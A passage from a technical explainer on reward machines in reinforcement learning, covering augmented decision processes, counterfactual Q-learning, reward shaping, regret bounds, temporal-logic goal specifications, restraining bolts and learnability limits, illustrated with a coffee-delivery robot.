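In run A, the person asks in the first state and is silent afterwards. If the labels describe only the states that follow an action, the machine never reads the request and wrongly gives −1 for the delivery. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) avoids this by adding an empty step before the first state, so that the machine reads that state's label too. The machine then reaches $u_1$ before the robot has moved.

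Papers define reward machines differently, and the definition can change how many nodes a goal needs. *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, attaches each reward to a pair of nodes, $\delta_r(u, u')$. Under that definition the coffee machine would need four nodes, because each pair can have only one reward, but staying at $u_0$ must earn 0 if nothing happens and −1 if the robot delivers unwanted coffee. The two extra nodes would record that a delivery has just happened.

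### The augmented decision process

The agent now chooses its actions by looking at the pair $(s, u)$, which is its augmented state. These pairs form an ordinary MDP with transition probabilities

$$P'(s', u' \mid s, u, a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and reward

$$R'\big((s, u), a, (s', u')\big) = \delta_r(u, L(s, a, s')).$$

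The reward is Markov because it depends only on the current node $u$, the current state, the action and the next state. Earlier events affect it only through $u$. The next node depends only on the same four quantities, so the agent can track it without storing the history. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy on the pairs of state and node earns the same expected return in the augmented process as under the original history-dependent reward.

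For the coffee robot, 12 states and two nodes make the same 24 combinations as the extra bit did, of which 18 can occur.

The values of these states show what the node adds. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the person is silent and no further requests will come:

| Robot | Value at $u_1$ | Value at $u_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Office, no coffee | 0.590 | 0 |
| Hall, no coffee | 0.656 | 0 |
| Kitchen, no coffee | 0.729 | 0 |
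| Kitchen, coffee | 0.81 | 0 |
| Hall, coffee | 0.9 | 0 |
| Office, coffee | 1 | 0 |

From the kitchen without coffee, the robot delivers on its fourth action, so the value at $u_1$ is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. From the office without coffee, it delivers on its sixth, so the value is $0.9^5$, or about 0.590. At $u_0$, the robot does best by never delivering. Under the original 12-state description, both columns must have the same values.

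### Training an agent on the machine

Any standard algorithm can learn from the augmented state. *Q-learning*, for example, keeps an estimate $q(s, u, a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ and behaving as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

$$q(s, u, a) \leftarrow q(s, u, a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', u', a') - q(s, u, a)\big].$$

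Suppose the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. The first requested delivery raises the estimate for delivering at $u_1$ to 0.5. On the next such trip, the estimate for carrying coffee from the hall to the office rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Each further trip extends the nonzero estimates one step back along the route. The estimates eventually become exact if the robot keeps trying every action in every augmented state.

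With this method, a robot that walks from the hall to the kitchen at $u_1$ learns nothing about the same walk at $u_0$. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore reuse each experience for every node. Because the machine is known, the agent can calculate which reward and next node the same step would have produced from any other node. A single delivery at $u_1$ teaches the robot that delivering earns +1 there and would have earned −1 at $u_0$. They called this *Q-learning for reward machines* (QRM) in 2018 and kept separate estimates for each node. Their later version, *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM), uses the extra experiences to update one shared set of estimates. When the estimates form a table, the two methods are identical and provably converge to an optimal policy. With neural networks they differ, because QRM trains one network per node and CRM trains a single network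 that takes the node as an input.

The reuse is valid only if the node does not affect how the agent's state changes. Suppose a person waiting for coffee asks again 30% of the time at each step, and a person not waiting asks only 5% of the time. Ordinary Q-learning on the augmented state handles this because the node records whether the person is waiting. CRM would copy the waiting person's behaviour into the experiences for $u_0$, so its estimates would mix the two behaviours. The convergence proof excludes such cases by assuming that $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the same at every node, but human users may well violate this assumption.

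A third method, *hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines* (HRM), learns a separate skill for each move between nodes, such as "get coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses between skills. It tends to learn quickly, but it trains each skill to finish as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. An agent that has to take coffee to an office will go to the nearest coffee station, even if a slightly more distant one is on the way to the office.

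### Shaping rewards from the machine

An agent that earns nothing until a long task is complete may take a very long time to find its first reward. *Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that these additions leave the optimal policies unchanged if they have the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential. To calculate a potential from the reward machine, Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any event, find the best achievable return $v(u)$ from each node $u$, and set $\Phi = -v(u)$.

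In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Breaking one ends the task with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $v$ is 0.9 before the agent has coffee, 1 once it has coffee, and 0 once the task ends. Each step without coffee earns an extra 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, and each step with coffee earns an extra 0.1, which encourages the agent to fetch the coffee.

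But breaking a decoration also earns an extra 0.9 or 1.0, because the theorem requires all terminal nodes to have the same potential, whether the ending is good or bad. This does not make breaking decorations a better policy, because the discounted extras add up to 0.9 from the start whatever the agent does. For example, an agent that breaks one right away gets 0.9, and one that does nothing forever gets 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. However, an agent that is still learning may find the immediate 0.9 long before it learns what the smaller rewards add up to.

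The assumption that the agent can choose events also fits the coffee robot poorly, because the robot cannot make the person ask. The calculation would give $v(u_1) = 10$, as if the robot delivered a requested cup at every step. The shaping would leave the optimal policy unchanged but give the robot little guidance.

### What the experiments found

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM in three simulated worlds. The first was an office grid with four tasks, such as delivering coffee or patrolling four locations, which they ran 30 times. The second was a grid modelled on Minecraft, with ten crafting tasks on ten random maps. The third was a box of bouncing coloured balls, where the agent had to touch colours in a set order. QRM did best in all three. In the two grids, the hierarchical methods converged to worse policies, and in the office grid ordinary Q-learning had not reached the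 best policy by the end of training.

The later study repeated these tests with more methods and added HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot received a reward of 1,000 for each lap back and forth between two points. By the end of training, it completed about nine laps per episode with CRM and about six with HRM. The HRM robot ran at full speed until it reached each point and then overshot, while the CRM robot learned to slow down before turning. The underlying standard algorithm, which had the node added to its state but did not reuse experience, did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps.

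On a second task, the robot had to run past several markers and was rewarded only at the last one. HRM did best and reached the end in under 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and sometimes took 120 steps. Copying an experience to other nodes helps only if it would have earned a reward there, and an agent that never gets near the last marker has no such experience to copy. Shaping helped in the grids, except when combined with HRM, and did not help in the worlds with continuous states.

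The reuse also takes computing time. Average training times when one agent learned all the tasks in a world were:

| World | Q-learning or its neural version | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Coloured balls | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |

All the agents in these comparisons knew the current node, so the results measure the benefit of exploiting the machine's structure rather than of memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues also wrote all the machines themselves and scored the agents by the machines' rewards. The experiments show that agents can optimise a reward machine efficiently, but they do not test whether people can write machines that match what they want.

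### How the state space grows

Adding a machine multiplies the number of states by the number of nodes, so two nodes only double it. If the robot serves ten colleagues and must remember whether each has an outstanding request, the machine needs $2^{10}$ = 1,024 nodes.

Later theory asks how much of this growth a learner must pay for. The usual measure is *regret*, the total reward that an agent loses during learning compared with an optimal agent. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, Lin and Zhang (2024) note that a general-purpose algorithm on the augmented state cannot guarantee a regret below the order of

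$$\sqrt{H\,|U|\,|S|\,|A|\,T},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $T$ the total number of steps. With 1,024 nodes, this is 32 times as large as with one. The leading term in the guarantee for their own algorithm is of order $\sqrt{H\,|S|\,|A|\,T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not grow with the number of nodes. Since the designer supplies the machine, the agent has to learn only how its actions change the original state, and each step provides evidence about that for all nodes at once. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) similarly derives bounds whose main terms add a contribution from the states to one from the nodes, instead of multiplying the two.

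However, the improvement may appear only after many steps. Lin and Zhang's leading term is guaranteed to dominate only when $T$ is at least $H^3 |S|^3 |A|^2$. For the coffee robot, with 12 states, six actions (three moves, taking, delivering and waiting) and episodes of 20 steps, that is about 500 million steps. The guarantee therefore offers little assurance about early learning, which matters most in a real office. Lin and Zhang do report that their algorithm outperformed earlier ones in simulations.

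Their result also covers *probabilistic reward machines*, in which the same event can lead to different nodes by chance. In their warehouse example, when a robot arrives to collect an item, there is a 20% chance that the item is not ready. The agent can no longer calculate the node from the events alone, so their algorithm has to observe the node.

### Which events to name

A reward machine can treat two histories differently only if their event labels differ. If the coffee robot's designer includes a label for "delivered" but forgets one for "asked", adding nodes will not let the machine track whether anyone asked. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that without suitable labels a reward machine may be unable to express even a Markov reward.

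Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) mention in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that the labelling function can return the whole transition if the user has nothing better to offer. For the coffee robot, this would create up to 12 × 6 × 12 = 864 different labels in place of four sets of events, and the designer would have to decide what each label does at each node. Well-chosen events reduce this work by leaving out details the machine can ignore.

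The exact wording of a label can matter too. The coffee reward machine reads "asked" at every step while the person is asking, so a request that lasts three steps produces three labels. This does no harm if the machine tracks only whether a request is outstanding. A machine that counted requests would count this one three times, so it would have to read "started asking" instead.

The events must also be detectable. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) observe in *Neural Reward Machines* that most work assumes a perfect labelling function. Learning a labelling function from camera images can take a lot of labelled data. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* drops the labelling function, so the environment only has to supply states and rewards. Neither approach can detect an event that left no trace in the agent's state, so the machine stays at $u_0$ after the corridor request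 in run C.

### How many nodes to use

The grouping of histories described earlier determines the smallest possible number of nodes. With fewer, the designer can again only fit an average. Extra nodes don't make the reward wrong, but an agent that doesn't share experience between nodes has to learn the same behaviour several times.

Flexible goals often need more nodes than strict ones. To build a bridge in the Minecraft-like world, the agent must collect iron and wood and then use a factory. If iron has to come first, three nodes are enough before the task ends. If either can come first, the machine needs four, for "nothing", "iron", "wood" and "both". Collecting $k$ things in any order takes $2^k$ nodes, counting the one where all $k$ are collected. One of the coloured-ball tasks required the agent to touch three pairs of colours, each in a set order, but let it interleave the pairs. Each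 pair has three stages of progress, which makes $3^3$ = 27 combinations.

Toro Icarte and colleagues accepted this drawback. An earlier description of the crafting tasks had forced the agent to collect materials in a fixed order, and they removed the unnecessary restrictions so that the agent could start with whichever material was closer. Designers can also write the goal in temporal logic and have software translate it into a machine, but the resulting machine must still distinguish the same histories.

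### When to reward progress

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each node as a record of how far the agent has advanced towards its goal. Rewarding the agent for every advance can change which behaviour is best.

Suppose the coffee robot's designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for taking a cup while a request is outstanding, and the robot can also put the cup back. Starting in the kitchen, taking a cup and delivering the coffee is worth 0.2 + 0.729 = 0.929. Taking the cup and putting it back forever earns 0.2 at every second step, which is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.05, so the robot never leaves the kitchen. A third node for "cup already taken for this request" would fix the problem, because the machine could then give the bonus only once per request. Shaping with a potential avoids the problem without adding a node.

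Giving no reward for progress also has a drawback. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks whose rewards mark the steps at which memory has to change from tasks whose rewards do not. The coffee robot's task is of the second kind. The robot earns 0 whether or not it hears a request, and the request affects its reward only at delivery. Because its state includes the node, the robot does not need a reward for noticing the request, but a robot that had to learn what to remember would get no immediate help from the reward.

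Designers can also get the relative sizes of rewards wrong. In the example with decorations, breaking one ends the task with a reward of 0, and so does running out of time without delivering. An agent that has no chance of reaching the office is therefore indifferent between standing still and breaking a decoration. A penalty for breakages would fix this, but only if the designer thinks of it. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines make goals that extend over time easier to write down, but do not in general solve the problem of side effects that the designer forgot to penalise.

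### Beyond a finite number of nodes

Now suppose each request is for a separate cup, and requests can pile up without limit. No reward machine can express this goal. If a machine has $N$ nodes, at least two of the request counts 0, 1, …, $N$, say $i < j$, must lead to the same node. If the robot then delivers $j$ cups and nobody asks again, the last cup should earn −1 after $i$ requests and +1 after $j$. But the machine starts from the same node and reads the same labels in both cases, so it gives the same reward.

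Reward machines can distinguish histories only by patterns that finite-state machines can recognise, known as *regular languages*. This restriction is often mild in practice. If there are never more than ten outstanding requests, 11 nodes are enough to count them. The household with two discount rates is a harder case, because any finite machine eventually runs out of nodes for the step number.

*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the machine. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues say that such a machine with two or more counters is as powerful as a general-purpose computer. They propose a smaller extension that adds a stack, a memory where items can be added or removed only at the top. In their example, an agent enters a maze, finds a treasure and must leave by retracing its path. The machine puts each move on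 the stack as the agent goes in, then takes the moves off in reverse order as the agent comes out.

Both kinds of memory enlarge the augmented state. In an episode of $n$ steps with at most one new request per step, a count of requests takes at most $n + 1$ values. Remembering a path requires far more values, since ten moves in four possible directions can produce $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 different stacks.

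Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that read only the top $k$ items on the stack. In the maze, one item is enough, because the next move reverses the latest one still on the stack. They prove that this restriction doesn't reduce the best achievable value if all augmented states that the policy can't distinguish have the same value and the same optimal actions. This condition is stricter than necessary. With discounting, two states with the same position and top item can have different values because one has more moves left, even though the same move is optimal in both.

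### Noisy rewards

Sometimes the reward varies by chance. A person might rate requested coffees anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how each cup turned out. An ordinary reward machine always outputs the same number for the same node and events, so it cannot reproduce these ratings.

Corazza and colleagues define a *stochastic reward machine* for such cases. It has the usual nodes, initial node and transition function, but the output $\sigma(u, \ell)$ for node $u$ and label $\ell$ is a probability distribution, from which the environment draws the reward. The machine has finitely many of these distributions, and Corazza and colleagues concentrate on ones with bounded ranges. Transitions between nodes are still deterministic, unlike those in Lin and Zhang's probabilistic machines. For the coffee robot, the designer would replace the +1 for a requested delivery with a uniform distribution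 from 0.5 to 1.5. QRM still finds an optimal policy if it draws a reward from the relevant distribution for each update.

Corazza and colleagues also prove that two stochastic machines lead to the same optimal policy if their outputs have the same averages at every step of every label sequence. A designer who already knows the machine can therefore replace each distribution with its average and get an ordinary reward machine. The noise matters much more to someone learning an unknown machine from observed rewards, because a learner that treats every fluctuation as part of the machine's structure will keep adding nodes to explain it.

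The replacement is safe only for somebody who cares solely about the expected return. For the risk-averse person described earlier, the spread of the ratings matters as well, so the agent must remember the running total. If ratings can fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, that total has infinitely many possible values, and a finite set of nodes cannot record them all.

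## Writing the goal in temporal logic

To write a reward machine by hand, the designer must choose the nodes and decide what every set of events does at each one. It is often easier to write a rule such as "a delivery counts if somebody asked earlier and no cup has arrived since" in temporal logic and let software build the machine.

### Operators for the future and the past

The simplest formulas of *linear temporal logic* (LTL) are event labels such as "asked" and "delivered", which are true at some steps and false at others. Longer formulas combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with operators that refer to other steps:

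| Future operator | True now if | Past operator | True now if |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next step | Y φ (previously) | φ held at the previous step |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or later | O φ (once) | φ holds now or held earlier |
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step | H φ (always so far) | φ holds now and held at every earlier step |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | φ S ψ (since) | ψ holds now or held earlier, and φ has held at every step after that |

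For example, G(asked → F delivered) requires that every request eventually leads to a delivery. It allows the robot to deliver coffee nobody requested. The robot cannot break this rule in any finite time, because it could still deliver the coffee later.

LTL originally described infinite runs. A robot's history is always finite, so many researchers use *LTL on finite traces* (LTLf), which has the same future operators but adds a last step, written Last. Having a last step can change what a formula means. On an infinite run, GF p means that p keeps recurring, and FG p means that p eventually holds for good. On a finite trace, both mean only that p holds at the last step, as Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) note in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*.

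*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) also uses LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions. Suppose a café gives away every second cup. A machine with two nodes can track whether the number of deliveries so far is even, but no LTLf formula can express this condition if "delivered" is the only label. LDLf can, because it covers every pattern that a finite-state machine can recognise.

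### The coffee goal as a formula

The coffee robot should earn +1 when this past-time formula is true:

$$\text{delivered} \wedge \mathsf{Y}(\neg\text{delivered}\ \mathsf{S}\ \text{asked}).$$

It says that a delivery is happening now and that, up to the previous step, no delivery had happened since a request. If the robot delivers and the part after the "and" is false, it earns −1. Let $m$ stand for the formula inside the brackets. On a short trace, the values are

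| Step | Events | $m$ before the step | Formula | Reward | $m$ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | asked | false | false | 0 | true |
| 1 | none | true | false | 0 | true |
| 2 | delivered | true | true | +1 | false |
| 3 | delivered and asked | false | false | −1 | true |
| 4 | delivered | true | true | +1 | false |

Small mistakes in a formula can matter a lot. Without the operator Y, the formula would use the value of $m$ after the delivery instead of before it. At step 2, $m$ is already false, so the robot would earn +1 only if the person asked at the moment of delivery.

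The same goal in LTLf is

$$\mathsf{F}\big(\text{asked} \wedge \mathsf{X}(\neg\text{delivered}\ \mathsf{U}\ (\text{delivered} \wedge \text{Last}))\big).$$

After each step, the software treats the history so far as a complete trace and gives the reward if the formula is true of it. The past-time version is easier to read here because it starts from the delivery and refers back to earlier steps.

### From a formula to a memory

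Nobody has to search the history to evaluate $m$. It is true after step $t$ if the person asked at that step, or if it was true before and the robot did not deliver:

$$m_t = \text{asked}_t \vee (\neg\text{delivered}_t \wedge m_{t-1}).$$

This is the extra bit from the first section. The reward machine is at $u_1$ when $m$ is true and at $u_0$ when it is false.

The method works for any past-time formula. Each temporal operator needs at most one bit, which the software updates from the current events and the previous bits. A formula with $k$ temporal operators therefore needs at most $2^k$ nodes.

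Translators usually produce a *deterministic finite automaton*, which resembles a reward machine but marks some nodes as accepting instead of outputting rewards. The formula is true whenever the automaton is at an accepting node. The automaton for the coffee formula has four nodes, because it must record both $m$ and whether the latest step earned the reward. The automaton for the −1 formula also has four. Only six of the 16 combinations of their nodes can occur. Two nodes are enough when rewards are attached to transitions.

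Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove used past-time formulas in 1996. Gaon and Brafman cite that work and a 2006 paper by Thiébaux and colleagues as early methods for efficiently adding the necessary memory to the state. In 2018, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi used LTLf and LDLf instead. In their method, a designer lists formulas $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_m$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_m$, and software turns each formula into an automaton. The augmented state consists of the original state and the current node of every automaton, and each step earns the sum of the $r_i$ whose automata are at accepting nodes. They proved that the resulting process is equivalent to the original one. In 2019, Camacho and colleagues proposed reward machines as a common format into which software can translate several such languages.

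For future-time formulas, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Suppose every person has a badge with $n$ binary digits, which the robot reads one digit at a time, and the robot should serve only people whose badge it has already read that day. An LTLf formula can compare two badges digit by digit, so its length grows roughly with $n^2$. But the automaton needs a different node for each set of badges the robot could have read. There are $2^n$ possible badges, so it needs at least $2^{2^n}$ nodes, which is 256 for three digits and more than four billion for five. A past-time formula for the same task would need at least $2^n$ operators, because $k$ operators give at most $2^k$ nodes.

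### One rule for several environments

A formula can also carry over to a new environment better than a set of rewards. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that can be pictured as a robot choosing between two routes. On the first, the robot always bumps into a table once and then reaches the goal. On the second, it gets stuck against a table forever with probability $p$, and otherwise reaches the goal without a bump. The robot should maximise its chance of reaching the goal without any bump, so the second route is better for every $p$ below 1.

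Suppose the goal earns 1, each step in contact with a table costs $r$, and the discount factor is 0.8. A stuck robot pays $r$ at every step, which adds up to $5r$. The second route then has the higher return if

$$0.8(1-p) - 5pr > 0.8 - r, \quad\text{or}\quad (1 - 5p)\,r > 0.8p.$$

At $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 works. At $p = 0.3$, the left side is negative for every positive penalty, so no penalty works.

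The formula ¬bumped U goal expresses the rule directly. Its automaton tracks whether a bump has happened, and the robot earns 1 for reaching the goal only if none has. The first route then earns nothing, and the second is better whatever the value of $p$.

### Restraining bolts

So far, the agent and the formula have used the same description of the world. De Giacomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They borrow the term "restraining bolt" from *Star Wars*, where it is a device that owners attach to a droid to limit what it does. In their version, an agent already has its own state and rewards, and a separate authority adds rules written in terms of features that the agent does not observe.

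One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It observes its own position and the locations of people and items, and earns a reward for each delivery. The authority wants it to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. These rules depend on who each person is, how old they are and what they have already received, none of which is in the robot's state.

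The bolt is a set of LTLf or LDLf formulas over the authority's features, with a reward for each formula. At every step, its sensors determine which features are true, and software moves the automata to their next nodes. The agent receives two things:

- the bolt's rewards, added to its own,
- the current node of each automaton.

The agent does not receive the authority's features. Nobody has to describe how those features relate to the agent's state, because the world (or a simulator) produces both. The authority can attach the same bolt to a different robot without knowing how that robot represents the world.

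The agent needs to observe the nodes as well as the rewards. If the coffee robot's bolt had a microphone in the corridor, the microphone would detect the request in run C and the bolt would move to $u_1$. The robot would observe this node before deciding whether to hand over the cup, whereas the reward alone would come too late to inform that decision. So the robot still depends on the bolt's sensors after training.

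### When the bolt's memory is enough

De Giacomo and colleagues present a theorem that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own state and the automaton nodes alone. They start with a process whose state contains the agent's state $s$, the authority's features $\ell$ and the nodes $q$. The rewards depend only on $s$, $q$ and the action and their next values, so $\ell$ is not needed to calculate them. The remaining step is to show that $\ell$ does not help to predict what happens next:

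$$P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, \ell, a) = P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, a).$$

The argument relies on the fact that the next node $q'$ follows from $q$ and $\ell'$, without $\ell$. This fact does not imply that $s'$ and $\ell'$ are independent of $\ell$, and they often are not.

In the party experiment, people sit in fixed places, so the robot can learn which table has the minor. If people swapped seats every evening, a robot holding a beer at a table could have the same state and nodes whether an adult or a minor was sitting there, even though it should serve only the adult. The theorem therefore also requires that the hidden features do not improve prediction further once the agent has $s$ and $q$. The authority can sometimes meet this condition by adding a node that records the relevant fact, such as the age of the person at each table.

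*Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) addresses an earlier question about the authority's choice of features. It gives conditions under which different ways of connecting propositions to a robot's observations are enough to express a particular task.

### The experiments with bolts

De Giacomo and colleagues tested their method in simulation:

| Task | What the agent observes | What the bolt adds |
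|---|---|---|
| Breakout, a video game about breaking bricks with a ball | paddle position, ball position and direction | which bricks remain; the agent must clear columns from left to right |
| Sapientino, a grid with seven colours and three cells of each | robot's position and orientation | cell colours and a signal when the robot marks a cell; it must visit the colours in order |
| Cocktail party with two guests | robot, people and items | identity, age and items received |

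In Breakout, an agent that could shoot at the bricks learned to follow the rule in a five-minute run with a 4 × 6 wall. An agent that could only move the paddle had an hour-long run with a 4 × 5 wall. The two agents learned different behaviour from the same rule. The party robot took about a minute to find a policy that satisfied its rules. In every task, extra rewards for progress through the automaton sped up learning.

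These results show that an agent can follow rules about features it does not observe, at least in small simulated worlds. They are less informative about reliability, because De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that the agent would always find a policy consistent with the rules. They note that this policy is generally not optimal.

A bolt also does not physically stop an agent from breaking the rules. The agent may break them during training, and De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that it will obey them afterwards. The rules may be impossible to satisfy, or the agent's other rewards may outweigh the bolt's. If serving a beer to a minor earns 1 for the delivery and loses only 0.5 from the bolt, the best policy is to serve it. The authority must therefore know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are. To verify a trained policy formally, it would also need a model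 of how the agent's actions affect the hidden features, which it does not need for training.

### Goals without a deadline

The bolt gives its reward as soon as the history so far satisfies a formula. With ordinary LTL, the agent tries to maximise the probability that its entire infinite run satisfies the formula. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that this makes many simple goals impossible to learn with a guarantee.

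Their basic example amounts to a robot facing two doors. One leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Each attempt to open either door succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing changes. For the formula F goal, the best policy is to keep trying the correct door, which succeeds eventually with probability 1. Until a door opens, however, the robot has no evidence about which door to choose. To be right with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it needs at least

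$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. With $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 160 attempts if $p = 0.01$ and about 16,000 if $p = 0.0001$. Because the robot does not know $p$, no number of attempts chosen in advance is enough.

The usual standard for a guarantee is *PAC*, for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learned policy must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on unknown transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that a learner can meet this standard for an LTL formula in all environments only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always settles whether it is true. This limit applies even to a learner that can try any action in any state. The converse also holds, so the standard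 can be met for every finitary formula.

"Every request eventually gets a coffee" is therefore not learnable in this sense. Giving each request a ten-step deadline does not make the rule learnable, because it still applies forever, but limiting the whole rule to the first 500 steps does.

Despite the theorem, learning can still succeed in a given office. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, designed rewards and discount factors with which an algorithm provably converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't bound the number of samples needed. When Yang and colleagues ran the algorithm on an example like the two doors, it eventually succeeded for every $p$ they tried, from 0.1 down to 0.001, but the number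 of samples it needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

A designer who knows the smallest nonzero transition probability can get a guarantee. Another option is an algorithm that reports how close to optimal its policy is, though the report may be uninformative.

Translating the formula into rewards does not by itself remove the difficulty. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) left open whether a translation could preserve optimal policies without knowledge of the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proposes a translation to average rewards that preserves optimality. But Yang and colleagues point out that learning with average rewards over unlimited time also has no guarantee without further assumptions.

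The theorem doesn't apply to the coffee robot because the robot maximises a discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $p = 0.0001$, even the correct door has a value of only about 0.01, because it will probably take thousands of steps to open. Choosing the wrong door therefore barely lowers the robot's expected return.

### Discounting the formula

Some researchers therefore add discounting to the logic. Littman and colleagues let each temporal operator expire at random, with the same probability at every step. "Always g" then requires g only until the operator expires.

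Suppose one action always keeps the agent in a good state, and another keeps it there with probability 0.9999 per step. Under ordinary LTL, the agent's chances of satisfying the goal "always stay in the good state" are 1 with the first action and 0 with the second, so a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can make it choose the wrong action. If the "always" operator instead expires with probability 0.1 per step, the chances become 1 and about 0.999. The agent can then learn a nearly optimal policy from finite data, but only because staying forever now counts for barely more than staying a long time.

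Alur and colleagues study a version without random expiry. Each formula has a value between 0 and 1. If p first becomes true after $n$ steps, $\mathsf{F}_\lambda p$ is worth $\lambda^n$, which falls as $n$ grows. If p first becomes false after $n$ steps, $\mathsf{G}_\lambda p$ is worth $1 - \lambda^n$, and it is worth 1 if p never becomes false. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger.

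This can change the best policy. Suppose the coffee robot can take a safe route that always delivers after 20 steps, or a shortcut that delivers after 5 steps but leaves the robot stuck forever 20% of the time. The values of "eventually delivered" are

| Route | No discounting | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 0.818 | 0.358 |
| Shortcut | 0.8 | 0.761 | 0.619 |

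The safe route is better only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.985. Discounting can be more worrying for safety rules. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a policy that is certain to cause an accident after 100 steps scores $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 0.994. A policy with a 1% chance of an immediate accident and no risk afterwards scores 0.99. A designer who cares whether an accident ever happens would choose the second policy, but the first scores higher. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, and the person should have a say in choosing it.

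Using different discount factors for different operators has its own cost. Alur and colleagues compare four ways of writing a goal:

| Goal written as | Memory for an optimal policy | Best policy when the environment is known | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with discounted rewards | finite | computable | possible |
| LTL | finite | computable | impossible |
| Discounted LTL, any discount factors | may be infinite | open problem | possible |
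| Discounted LTL, one discount factor | finite | computable | possible |

For formulas with a single discount factor, they show how to build a reward machine whose discounted rewards reproduce the formula's value. The machine can still need a lot of memory. In one of their examples, an agent can leave a state whenever it likes, and the formula $\mathsf{G}_\lambda p \wedge \mathsf{F}_\lambda \neg p$ requires it both to stay and to leave. The best compromise is to leave after $k$ steps, where $\lambda^k$ is close to one half. The agent must therefore count to 7 if $\lambda = 0.9$ and to 69 if $\lambda = 0.99$, although the undiscounted formula would require no counting.

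### Rankings from an automaton

Even with an automaton, the designer usually has to choose numerical rewards. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use the automaton to rank trajectories instead, and then learn a reward from the rankings. Their simplest score for a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$\text{score}(\tau) = w_s N_s(\tau) - w_d\,d(\tau),$$

where $N_s$ is the number of subgoals that the agent completed in the right order, $d$ is its final distance from the next one, and $w_s$ is much larger than $w_d$. With weights of 10 and 1, a run that collects a key and ends two squares from the next subgoal scores 8. A run that ends one square from the key scores −1, so the first run ranks higher.

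A learned reward $\hat r((s, q), a)$ must then reproduce the rankings. For each pair of a better run $\tau_p$ and a worse run $\tau_n$, training reduces the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; c - [\hat R(\tau_p) - \hat R(\tau_n)]\big),$$

where $\hat R$ is the return under the learned reward and $c$ is the desired margin. Only the order of the scores matters here, not their size. The reward takes the automaton node $q$ as an input, so the method learns the numbers but not the memory. In the *static* version, the agent learns the reward once, from random behaviour. In the *dynamic* version, it repeatedly ranks new runs and updates both the reward and the policy.

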